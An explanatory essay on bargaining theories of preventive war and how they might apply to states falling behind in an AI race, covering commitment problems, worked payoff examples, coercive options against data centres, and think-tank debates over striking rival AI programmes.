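# AI, shifts of power and the risk of preventive war

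## Why a shift of power can lead to war

A preventive war is a war that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces the idea that such wars grow out of uneven growth between states back to Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. Writers on artificial intelligence now argue that advanced AI could make one state much stronger than the rest in a short time, and that the states behind it might threaten or attack its AI programme while they still had the means to resist. How seriously to take that danger depends partly on what AI turns out to be able to do. It also depends on why states fight over changes in their relative strength, a question political scientists had studied for decades before anyone applied it to AI.

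### Terms

A power shift is a change in how well each of two states would fare in a war between them. The leading state is the one ahead in developing advanced AI, and a lagging state is any state behind it. A lagging state can become the leading state.

A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger, although it does not expect the rival to attack soon. It makes a pre-emptive attack when it believes that the rival is about to attack. Coercion means using threats or limited harm to make another state change its conduct. A lagging state that threatens to damage a data centre unless the leader slows down is using coercion, while one that wrecks the data centre to set the leader back is making a preventive attack. In practice the two can overlap, since a small act of sabotage may both delay a programme and serve as a warning. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a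 proposal under which rivals would deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, relies on coercion.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of them. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear-armed ones. Imposing its will on nuclear-armed states would be difficult because they try to maintain a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear first strike. The physical side of an AI programme, which an attacker could damage, includes compute and fabs. Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers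 use to train and run AI. Fabs are factories that make semiconductor chips.

### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

Wars are costly to both sides, yet they recur. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) treats this as the central puzzle and illustrates it with two people who may keep $100 if they can agree how to split it. They can instead fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

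The same holds for states under fairly weak assumptions. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1, A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost them a and b respectively. If neither state likes gambling for its own sake, A prefers any share above p − a to fighting, and B prefers any division that leaves A with less than p + b. The bargaining range between those two figures has width a + b, the joint cost of the war, so as long as war costs anything, there is some deal that both sides prefer to fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from such a deal, not just that the attacker expected to gain by fighting.

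Fearon gives little weight to the idea that states fight because some things, such as a throne, cannot be divided, since states can pay each other or trade one issue against another. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and denies that indivisibility is a separate explanation for war. The two sides could hold a lottery for the throne with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the destruction of a war. They don't because the loser might refuse to honour the result.

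Two explanations survive, private information and commitment problems.

Private information matters because leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that the other side does not, and they often have reason to lie about them. If both players in the $100 game feel sure of winning, each will hold out for at least $80 and no split will satisfy both. They could in principle share what they know, but admitting weakness gets a state a worse deal, and explaining its strength may reveal its plan. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even, provided Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew the quality of its own untested army. Fearon argues that Japan could not have persuaded the Russians of its strength by announcing it, and that explaining how it planned to win would have made winning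 less likely.

The private-information account fits some wars badly. Powell points out that in the standard models, a state that knew exactly what its opponent would settle for would always concede that much, because it would do better by conceding than by fighting. Britain did nearly the opposite in 1939, when its leaders became less willing to accommodate Hitler as they learned more about his aims in the East. Powell concedes that what would have happened if both governments had known everything is a matter of judgement. The account also fits many civil wars badly, because they go on for years after each side has learned what to expect from the other.

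A commitment problem can arise even when neither side is hiding information. It occurs when a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep the deal once it is stronger. Within a country, courts can enforce a contract against a party that regrets it, but no such authority can enforce agreements between states.

In Fearon's account of preventive war, a rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it would willingly promise its declining rival generous terms for years to come. But both states know that once power has shifted, the rising state can demand more, and the declining state will have to give way because its threat to fight will have lost much of its force. The declining state therefore cannot rely on the promise after the shift. It attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, in Fearon's words, even if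 it does not expect an invasion. This can happen without either state being especially greedy or mistaken about the other's motives.

Pre-emptive war has a related logic, which James Fearon illustrates with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Fearon doubts that this problem alone often starts wars between states, because the European powers of 1914 had been at peace for years with the same weapons and the same supposed advantage to moving first. But a large first-strike advantage shrinks the set of deals that both sides have reason to keep, which makes the other causes of war more dangerous.

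### A worked example

A simplified version of the model shows what makes attack more or less attractive to a lagging state. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 today and F = 9 over the whole of the future, and the leading state is about to pull ahead. The lagging state wins with probability p1 = 0.5 if it fights now and p2 if it fights later. Either war would cost it c = 1, and the winner takes everything from then on.

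Attacking now gives the lagging state p1(1 + F) − c, which is half of 10, less 1, or 4.

To buy peace the leader can hand over all of today's stake, worth 1. It cannot bind itself about the future. Once it is ahead it will concede only enough to keep the lagging state from fighting at that point, which is p2F − c, or nothing at all if that sum is below zero. The best peace that the lagging state can hope for is therefore 1 + max(0, p2F − c), and attack pays when

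p1(1 + F) − c > 1 + max(0, p2F − c).

With these numbers the condition holds whenever p2 is below about 0.44.

| Later chance of winning (p2) | Cost of war (c) | Value of attacking now | Value of the best peace on offer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 | Peace |
| 0.4 | 1 | 4 | 3.6 | Attack |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | Attack |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

The waste is easy to see in the third row. Suppose that a war would also reduce the leader's payoff by 1. War now would then be worth 4 to each side, while a permanent even split of everything, starting today, would be worth 5 to each. The leader would sign such an agreement today but break it tomorrow, and the lagging state knows this.

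In the last row, the cost of war (c) is 5, as it might be for a nuclear war, and the lagging state no longer does better by attacking. In this example, raising c from 1 to 3 leaves the threshold at 0.44, because a higher cost makes fighting now less attractive but also lets the leader offer less later, by the same amount. Once c reaches 4, the lagging state does not do better by attacking, however far it expects to fall. A poor chance of success has a similar effect. With c = 1 and p1 at 0.2 or lower, the lagging state does better to accept what it can get today.

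Whether a government attacks depends on the cost of war relative to the value of the future. Leaders who thought their own survival was at stake might put F at 20 instead of 9. At c = 5 and p2 = 0.1, attack would then be worth 5.5, compared with 1 for peace. In the model, therefore, nuclear weapons rule out preventive war only for governments that fear the war more than a future under a much stronger rival.

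The example, like the Fearon model behind it, also assumes that a war settles the matter for good. That fits a war of conquest better than a raid on a research programme, which the victim may rebuild. Suppose that a successful attack secured only 3 of the 9 units of future value before the leader pulled ahead anyway. With c = 1 and p2 = 0.1, attacking would be worth half of 4, less 1, which is 1. Peace would be worth the same, so most of the reason for attacking would be gone.

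### How large and how fast a shift must be

Powell turned this reasoning into a general test. The bargaining surplus is what remains of everything there is to divide after subtracting what each side could secure by fighting now. It is the amount the two sides save by staying at peace. If the amount the rising state could secure by fighting grows by more than this surplus from this period to the next, no promise that the rising state has reason to keep will be enough, and bargaining breaks down even though neither side has any secrets.

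In the example the total is 10 and each side could secure 4 by fighting now, so the surplus is 2. If p2 is 0.1, the leader could later secure 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.1, which is 3.1 more than now. This gain exceeds the surplus, so war follows. On this test war is certain only when p2 is below about 0.22, whereas the earlier calculation gave 0.44. The figures differ because the earlier calculation assumes that the leader, once ahead, keeps the whole benefit of avoiding war, while the test allows the leader to pass that benefit on to the lagging state. When p2 is between 0.22 and 0.44, peace depends on whether the lagging state can still get good terms after the shift.

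Pre-emptive war works by the same mechanism. A state that keeps talking when it could strike first gives its opponent the chance to do so, which is itself a sudden shift of power. The test also covers bargaining over sources of strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967 or Czechoslovakia's border defences in 1938, where a concession today weakens one's position tomorrow. Advanced chips seem to be such a source, since whoever gets them can train better AI. Fearon notes, though, that a rising state may have reason to give away some of the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. He sees the old European practice of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory let others gain some too, as an example. AGI might also ease the commitment problem directly by making it possible for states to bind themselves, a possibility Rendall and colleagues mention.

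War can also start without a shift of power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may decide that fighting one war would cost less than deterring the rival indefinitely. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship, and that the country might have to consider starting a war at the best moment.

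### When a rival cannot see the shift clearly

The models so far assume that power shifts without any state choosing it, as it might through economic growth, and that everyone sees the shift coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts result from a state's decision to invest in its military. If the decision is fully visible, the rival's threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace holds. If the rival might not notice, the state has reason to try to present the new balance as a fait accompli. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

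In Debs and Monteiro's model, military investments take time to change the odds of victory, and the other side can attack in the meantime. A political scientist whose account of the Iraq War they had challenged singled out this time lag as the model's main innovation in a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva. A state can therefore be attacked over a weapons programme it does not have. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published on Political Violence at a Glance, notes that Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful, and would say the same if it were not. Debs and Monteiro give most attention to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the Bush administration believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme, but he did not.

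Uncertainty about a rising state's motives, unlike uncertainty about its programmes, may make preventive war less likely. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether its interests conflict with the rising state's. The declining state can contain the rising state in limited ways, short of war, which makes it less rewarding for a hostile state to pose as a friendly one. Cooperative behaviour then becomes believable enough to avert a preventive war even when the shift of power is large. In that model, preventive war remains rational only when the declining state knows that the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own. The worked example above assumes such incompatibility, since whatever one side gains the other loses. That assumption may not accurately describe a world in which one state leads in AI, especially if AI makes everyone much richer.

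### What the historical record adds

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) is the standard modern reference on declining powers and major war. Rendall and colleagues cite it for the claims that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared that a rival could gain a decisive advantage, and that the United States was ready to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis over a possible shift in the balance of power.

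The First World War shows both the force and the limits of the preventive motive. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could have hurt Germany without invading anyone, by pressing its policy in the Balkans harder at the expense of Austria-Hungary's stability. Russia might have wished to promise restraint there, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so nobody thought it worth proposing. Still, Fearon thinks it is hard to argue that this logic alone caused the war. At the start of the crisis, the Germans seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. The preventive motive made them more willing to risk war, but other causes, including private information, also contributed. Fearon cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that preventive considerations are rarely enough by themselves to cause a war.

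*War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions in Fearon's account are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is rather like explaining why a coin came up heads. A commitment problem over AI would therefore be a reason to think war more likely, but not enough to predict one.

### What would make an AI-driven shift different

The difference that writers on AI stress most is speed. Once AI systems can do much of the work of AI research, each generation could help to build a better one, and progress might keep accelerating, which the literature calls an intelligence explosion. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up without a collective agreement to slow down. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have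 to go through procurement and production before they change anything. Speed matters for the theory because the test for a breakdown in bargaining depends on how much power shifts in one period. A slow shift leaves time for a series of modest concessions, each made while the lagging state can still punish a breach, whereas a shift that takes months might leave time for only one.

The size of the shift also matters. Russia's growth before 1914 threatened Germany with a worse position in Europe. A decisive strategic advantage would leave the lagging state with only what the leader chose to let it keep. In the worked example, p2 would fall to nearly zero. Between nuclear powers, this would require AI to defeat a second-strike capability. Many people doubt that it could, including, according to Rendall and colleagues, the scholar who developed the bargaining model. If they are right, a lagging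 nuclear state keeps its main means of resistance whatever happens in AI, and the case for attacking early is much weaker.

The third difference is that the shift may be hard to see. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but satellite images of data centres do not show what is running inside them. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments could look at the same programme and reach quite different views of who is ahead and by how much. This adds a problem of private information to the commitment problem, and a lagging state must decide whether to act on a suspicion, as Debs and Monteiro describe. It may also never become suspicious, because policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may well dismiss it as science fiction. A government that does not believe power is shifting has no reason to fight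 a war to prevent it.

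## The case that states falling behind will use force

On this argument, a government that believes a rival is about to pull far ahead in AI can be expected to use force. Superintelligence would let its owner disempower every other state, so a lagging state that expects a rival to build it will regard doing nothing as accepting defeat. The leader cannot credibly promise restraint, and its AI programme depends on large facilities that others can find and damage. Force may then look like the lesser evil, even against a nuclear power.

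### The argument from disempowerment

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, the policy researcher Oscar Delaney gives a personal estimate of over 50% for the chance that a country that developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Its economy might outgrow the rest of the world's, or it might field new weapons that nobody else has or find a way to undermine other states' second-strike capability.

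Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such an advantage would require military capability to improve extremely fast or in a single jump. If it improved gradually, other states could keep up with projects of their own, or could see what was coming and interfere. The technology would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would much more clearly give a state this advantage than AGI would, because the benefits of AGI might go to whichever state spread it best through its economy, even if another state had built it first.

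Nuclear deterrence matters so much here because it protects a weaker nuclear state from a stronger one. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an all-out war between the United States and China, which the United States might win but would not start if winning meant losing a major American city. A state that could disable its rival's retaliatory forces would no longer have to weigh victory against such a loss. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised this danger in a 1990 joint statement, which aimed to remove the incentive to strike first by giving priority to nuclear forces that could survive an attack. If superintelligence made such forces vulnerable again, the lagging state would lose its main protection even before any attack.

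Delaney argues that a lagging state would much rather accept a rival's superintelligence than risk a nuclear war if the leader could guarantee that it would never use its advantage against others and would share the resulting wealth. But nothing would hold the leader to this guarantee. Treaties normally have some force because a state that breaks one loses trade and military cooperation. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would, by definition, have little to fear from such penalties, even for breaking promises it made before it had the advantage. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem, and it would leave the lagging state dependent on the leader's goodwill.

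Katzke and Futerman think that the leader probably could not hide a project on the necessary scale until it was finished. Its data centres and the fabs that supply them are also fixed in place. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This is a precedent for treating commercial computing as a military target, but a limited one, since Iran was already in a conflict and was not trying to stop anyone from developing superintelligence.

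Katzke and Futerman accept that provoking full-scale nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for the lagging state as letting the leader finish its AI programme. Their argument therefore depends on a limited attack that both sides would have strong reasons to keep from growing into a nuclear war. If the lagging state thought it could destroy enough of the programme to remove the leader's advantage, it might prefer some risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. Katzke, Futerman and Delaney all call such an attack pre-emptive, though it would be preventive in the sense defined earlier.

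By the same reasoning, the lagging state would have to attack before the leader had superintelligence. If an attack could still hold the leader back after that, superintelligence would not have given it a decisive advantage. Governments would therefore have to act on a forecast rather than wait for the leader to demonstrate what its system could do.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, predict that great powers will fear for their security and survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, and will forcibly prevent it, as Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates their view. These powers might begin with cyberattacks on data centres and go as far as physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. The three think the AI superpowers are already in this position, whether or not any government has adopted MAIM as policy.

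The argument so far identifies a motive for governments to use force, which is weaker than evidence that they would act on it. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this. They assume that states are rational, put survival first and understand what superintelligence could do, because people who want the United States to race for superintelligence make the same assumptions. They aim to show that anyone who accepts the case for racing should also expect rivals to consider war, though someone who rejects the assumptions can reject both conclusions.

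They also describe conditions under which a race might not lead to war. The leader's rivals might not know about the project, might not understand what is at stake, or might believe they can still win. A state that is a few months behind may prefer to try to catch up, which is less risky than attacking and could put it in the lead. If a breakthrough or a chip shortage then leaves it two years behind, it loses that hope and force becomes more attractive. So a leader that widens its lead to make itself safe may also remove its rival's main reason not to attack.

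### The rival AI deployment problem

A lagging state whose rival is close to deploying AI that could disempower it can acquiesce, seek an agreement or take coercive action. Some writers call this choice the rival AI deployment problem. The case for coercion rests largely on ruling out the other two options, so it is only as strong as the arguments against them.

Acquiescence means letting the leading state go ahead and making the best of the result. It makes sense for a state that trusts the leading state, as a close ally might, or that doubts the new system will change much. It may also make sense for a state that expects the worst but cannot prevent it. Acquiescing avoids a war now and may bring a share of the benefits, but the government has to hope that the leading state's present intentions are good and that its future governments will share them.

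An agreement would set limits before the leading state deployed the system, for example by having it accept inspections or share control of the technology. Delaney regards believable commitments not to misuse superintelligence as the best single way to reduce the risk of war, though a very difficult one. He wants to investigate whether AI could greatly improve lie detection, so that governments could check whether leaders meant to keep the treaties they signed. A leader's sincerity would not bind a successor, however. He also wants to investigate whether developers could build a system that would refuse to help its home country disempower others. This would address the problem more directly, provided that other states could verify the refusal and that the owner could not later train it away. A lagging state with only a month to act could not wait for such a mechanism, though one with a year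 might.

Coercive action would try to stop or slow the leader, or force it to accept terms. It can therefore be a way to reach an agreement. A lagging state might threaten to attack a data centre unless inspectors are let in, and a leader that took the threat seriously might concede more than it would for the sake of good relations. But the lagging state must also assure the leader that it won't attack if the leader complies, because otherwise the leader has nothing to gain by complying.

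### From threats to strikes

The mildest coercive option is a diplomatic threat. A lagging state could demand that the leading state pause or admit inspectors, and warn of consequences if it refuses. Because threats are easy to make, the leading state may not believe them.

Economic pressure is more convincing because it usually hurts the state that applies it. Sanctions might reduce the leading state's access to money and markets, and a country that supplies materials for making chips could withhold them. But these measures tend to work slowly, so a leading state that expected superintelligence within a year might put up with them until it no longer needed to.

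Espionage is a hostile act and can prepare the way for others, though it is not strictly coercion, since it need not threaten or harm anyone. Delaney thinks that a state with spies inside the leading project would have a decent idea of the project's capabilities and plans, which satellite images cannot provide. Spies can also help a lagging state catch up by stealing the leader's methods or models. Delaney notes that espionage will not always calm a government, since learning more about a rival's progress could make it more worried and so raise the risk of war.

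Cyber sabotage would be the first of these options to damage the programme directly. The attacker can deny responsibility and the victim can choose to overlook the incident, so both have a way to avoid escalation. But secrecy makes sabotage less useful as a threat. A state that only wants delay may be happy for the leading state to blame a software fault, but one that wants a change of policy has to tell the leading state, at least privately, who did the damage and what would make the sabotage stop.

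A blockade would be the lagging state's first open use of military force. The lagging state could try to stop chips, or the equipment for making them, from reaching the leader, and leave the leader to decide whether to fire the first shot. It could lift the blockade once it had a deal. But a blockade doesn't affect chips the leader has already installed, so it is most useful when the lagging state is worried about data centres the leader has yet to build. If the leader already has all the compute it needs, a blockade would achieve little.

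Strikes on data centres, power supplies or fabs would be the most severe step. The damage could take the leader much longer to repair, but the strikes would probably kill people and would be hard for the leader to overlook or for the attacker to deny.

A state might move from one of these measures to the next because the milder one had failed, or because there was no longer time for it to work. Sanctions might work if the leader's advantage were growing over ten years, but if it were growing over ten months, a government might go straight from warnings to sabotage within weeks. After one successful intrusion, the leader would tighten security and perhaps move some of its computing to better protected sites, so the lagging state might decide to use its remaining options before it lost them. The leader might also retaliate, after which both governments would find it harder to back down in public.

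Escalation could also stop at a low level. If cyber sabotage reliably set the leader back by a year each time, the lagging state would have little reason to risk a bombing campaign. Whether sabotage would escalate therefore depends partly on how long the damage lasts, which may differ greatly between software, data centres and fabs.

### What leaders would have to believe before striking

Before ordering a strike, leaders would need to believe that their rival was close to superintelligence, that the rival could then disempower them, that it would choose to do so, that the strike would work, and that they could bear the retaliation. Leaders could be fairly likely to hold each of these beliefs but not all five.

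Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lagging government sees an 80% chance that its rival will soon reach superintelligence, a 50% chance that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage (the bottom of Delaney's range), and a 50% chance that the rival would use that advantage to disempower it. If the government does nothing, its chance of being disempowered this way is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. A strike that halved this chance would reduce it by 10 percentage points. If the government regarded disempowerment and nuclear war as equally bad, and ignored all other harms, it would gain by striking only if the strike raised the chance of nuclear war by less than 10 points.

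One commenter on Delaney's article, who had spent some time on the question, put the chance that superintelligence would lead to a decisive strategic advantage at below 10%. Using 10% instead of 50% reduces the danger from doing nothing to 4% and the benefit of the strike to 2 percentage points. A government that thought nuclear war twice as bad as disempowerment could then accept an added risk of at most 1 point, which is a very small margin for an attack on a nuclear power. The disagreement over what superintelligence could do therefore changes the acceptable risk by a factor of five.

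The belief that a rival is close is hard to act on, because a strike can come too early or too late. If the rival is still years away, it has time to rebuild, and the attacker has started a conflict for little gain. If the attacker waits for clear proof, the rival may already have what it needs. Debs and Monteiro's work on the Iraq War shows that governments sometimes respond to this uncertainty by attacking a programme that does not exist.

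Intentions are no easier to judge, but people in the leading state sometimes write about them in public. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who in 2024 wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. That year a commission set up by the US Congress to study China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, and warned that AI could soon alter the balance of power among nations. A Chinese official could read such statements as evidence of what the United States would do with a decisive lead, or could discount them because neither a company nor an advisory commission decides how the US government will use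 force.

Leaders who expected to survive retaliation might still find it unbearable. If they attacked a nuclear power's most valuable industry, they could lose their trade and their own data centres, and perhaps end up in a conventional war. They would have to weigh these risks against a danger most of their citizens had never heard of.

### China and Russia

China has the strongest AI industry outside the United States, and Katzke and Futerman name it, along with Russia, as a nuclear power that might see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. Chinese strategists want what they call asymmetric strategic stability, which depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. An AI system that made the United States much less vulnerable would undermine that stability. China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, but Katzke and Futerman report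 that its nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on this. They also point out that an attack on an AI programme need not be nuclear, and that a non-nuclear attack might be more tempting because it seems less likely to bring full-scale retaliation.

China, however, is close enough to the United States to hope to catch up. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that American frontier models are only months ahead of China's. While the gap stays that small, China can compete by building, buying or stealing what it lacks, and a war would put its own AI programme at risk.

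It is also unclear whether Beijing thinks about AI as the argument requires. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a general-purpose technology to boost a wide range of industries and services. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, describes China's approach as a messy and still-developing mixture, in which AGI is moving up the government's list of priorities but is less central than in Silicon Valley. Neither account rules out a Chinese attack, because a government can fear something it does not pursue. But leaders who think of AI mainly as a way to improve factories and services are less likely to see a foreign laboratory as a mortal danger, though that could change quickly if an American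 system did something alarming.

Russia's position is in some ways more dangerous. It has little prospect of winning a race for superintelligence, so it has less reason to wait in the hope of catching up. Its standing as a great power depends heavily on its nuclear forces, which a rival's decisive strategic advantage would threaten. Katzke and Futerman also note that Russian military planners have recently suggested limited nuclear strikes, which might make Russian leaders more confident than others that they could keep a war limited. And since Russia has fewer advanced AI facilities to lose, a state that retaliated in kind against a Russian attack could not do as much damage. It would have to choose some other target, which could make the conflict harder to contain.

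Russia would also have to worry about more than one leading AI programme. Stopping an American project might leave China in front, and Russia could not be sure that Chinese dominance would suit it better. It might do better to keep both programmes at a similar level, and espionage and intermittent sabotage would suit that aim better than one large attack.

### Nuclear-armed states without frontier AI

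Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons, but none of them has an AI programme comparable to America's or China's. If superintelligence could defeat a second-strike capability, these states would have reason to worry early. Their arsenals are much smaller than those of Russia or the United States, so a leader would have fewer weapons to find and disable. They also have little hope of winning the race.

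Their means of stopping it are also weaker. Most of them could not put serious economic pressure on the United States or China, and a conventional attack on either would be very hard to carry out, with retaliation that would be even harder to survive. That leaves espionage, cyber sabotage and nuclear threats. A small nuclear power's threat to attack a large one over the contents of a data centre would not be very believable, because carrying it out would probably get the small power destroyed at once, while the loss of independence it was trying to prevent might never come.

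The obvious course for Britain and France is to acquiesce, staying close to the United States while bargaining for a share of influence over its AI. Israel would probably do much the same. France might be the least comfortable of the three, because it built its own nuclear force partly to avoid depending on American promises.

India and Pakistan may worry more about who gets access to superintelligence than about which state builds it. If the United States gave advanced military AI to India, Pakistan could face a large power shift without any AI breakthrough in the region. India would have the same concern about Chinese help to Pakistan. A leading state that shared its AI with a partner could therefore put the partner's neighbour under pressure to use force against the partner.

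North Korea has the most hostile relations with the United States, experience of cyber operations, and a government that sees its nuclear weapons as a guarantee of survival. It could therefore try sabotage, though it would be very unlikely to end an American programme by itself. Sabotage by a small state could also do unintended harm, because if the United States could not tell who was responsible, it might suspect China and retaliate against the wrong country. It becomes harder to know whom to deter as more governments have a motive for sabotage.

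### If China were ahead

The same reasoning applies to the United States if China takes the lead. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official who is deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program at CNAS, considers that possibility in *Superpowers and AGI*, which the think tank published on 27 August 2026. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without forecasting whether or when it will arrive. He then examines the choices Washington and Beijing would face while both are pursuing it, when one is close to achieving it, when only one has it, and when both do. These stages might be hard to tell apart if nobody could observe when AGI arrived.

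Stokes does not think that AGI would automatically bring dominance. The country that had it would need to turn it into wealth, military power or influence at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. CNAS still recommends that the United States hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, tracking how close AI systems are to important thresholds, and creating diplomatic channels with China and with allies, but it does not recommend bombing.

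Stokes includes force among the options he discusses. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as writing that a state could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама* ("Obama's adviser"), a Bulgarian news article, adds his reason, that states already treat cyberattacks to some extent as normal practice below the threshold of war. He puts missile and bomb attacks last, as the option that would be "the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk".

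TechRadar's headline presented the discussion of an option as a proposal, and its article attributed to Stokes the view that AGI is inevitable. But his report does list a preventive strike before China develops AGI among the possibilities, according to 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese-language news site. Stokes also told an online event that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. Such planning could make an attack easier to carry out, but it could also show officials how poor their evidence would be.

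Stokes's report takes military options seriously without assuming that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Doubting that advantage weakens the case for expecting war, since it leaves less reason to attack a country for building AGI. But the report also strengthens the case, because if governments think as Stokes does, they might consider force at a much lower level of danger than Delaney or Katzke and Futerman describe. The report is the work of a think tank and does not show that the US government has any such plan.

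William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, called it extremely reckless to strike Chinese data centres over how China might or might not use them in the future. He warned that a strike would risk a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers. Much of his objection applies to any preventive attack, since all such attacks punish a state for something it has not yet done. The objection is especially strong when the target is a data centre whose purpose outsiders cannot see.

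The reaction in China's state-run press was angrier. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* described talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure as indistinguishable from terrorism. It stressed that former and future officials had founded or worked at CNAS, and suggested that the think tank's ideas could enter official policy. It also warned that no country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids would be safe once others could label them a strategic threat, and called for open international cooperation on AI. The article on 华侨网 conceded that a think tank does not decide American policy, but said that airing such proposals poisons the atmosphere and that technological competition is no reason for war. Global Times represents part of the state media, and its commentary does not establish what the Chinese government would do.

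Neither Chinese article discusses what Beijing should do if the United States were about to build AGI, but TechRadar asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres to protect itself, and how anyone would verify that a country had AGI. An American who accepts the case for striking a China on the verge of dominance would find it hard to call Beijing irrational for reasoning the same way, and the United States is currently ahead.

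## The case that attacks on AI programmes are unlikely

A government that fears a rival's AI programme can try to catch up, negotiate or wait, and it will attack only if it thinks all of these are worse. Burdette and Demelash (2025) study that choice in detail for RAND, an American research organisation, in the working-paper version of *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They set aside the technical questions about AGI and examine how rapid progress towards it would affect relations between states. After working through three scenarios, they conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Both conclusions are judgements about a situation that has never occurred, and they rest on a framework of variables that make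 preventive attacks more or less likely.

### What would make an attack attractive

The final version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the study's four variables in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*: the kind of power shift a government expects, how well different preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether the government thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable.

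The risk of attack depends on how fast and lasting the expected power shift is, as well as how large. RAND finds the odds of attack highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. Other states would have time to adopt the same technology if a very large shift were spread over thirty years, or if a rival built AGI quickly but took years to get it into its factories and armed forces. Clark concludes that slow diffusion would lower the risk, because states that are behind would still feel able to catch up. Even a fast shift might not last, since some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. A government that hopes to steal its rival's model within months has little reason to bomb the data centre that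 produced it.

The effectiveness of a preventive measure depends mostly on how long it delays the rival. A three-month delay could put a state that is two months behind into the lead, but it would do little for one that is two years behind. A government that can slow its rival with milder measures, such as export controls, also has less need to attack.

An attacker would risk direct retaliation, escalation and lost trade. Clark reports that RAND wants countries to build dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. An attack would then take more effort and achieve less. It would be safest to do this work before anyone thinks AGI is close, so that no lagging state is tempted to attack while the work is unfinished.

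The last variable explains why the states furthest behind are not always the most dangerous. Britain is further behind the United States in AI than China is, but it does not expect to fight the United States or to face ruinous American demands. RAND counts both war and such demands from a rival that has become stronger as conflict. A government that considers conflict certain may prefer to fight while it is still relatively strong. It has less reason to attack if it thinks conflict is unlikely, because it would be starting a war to avoid one that might never happen.

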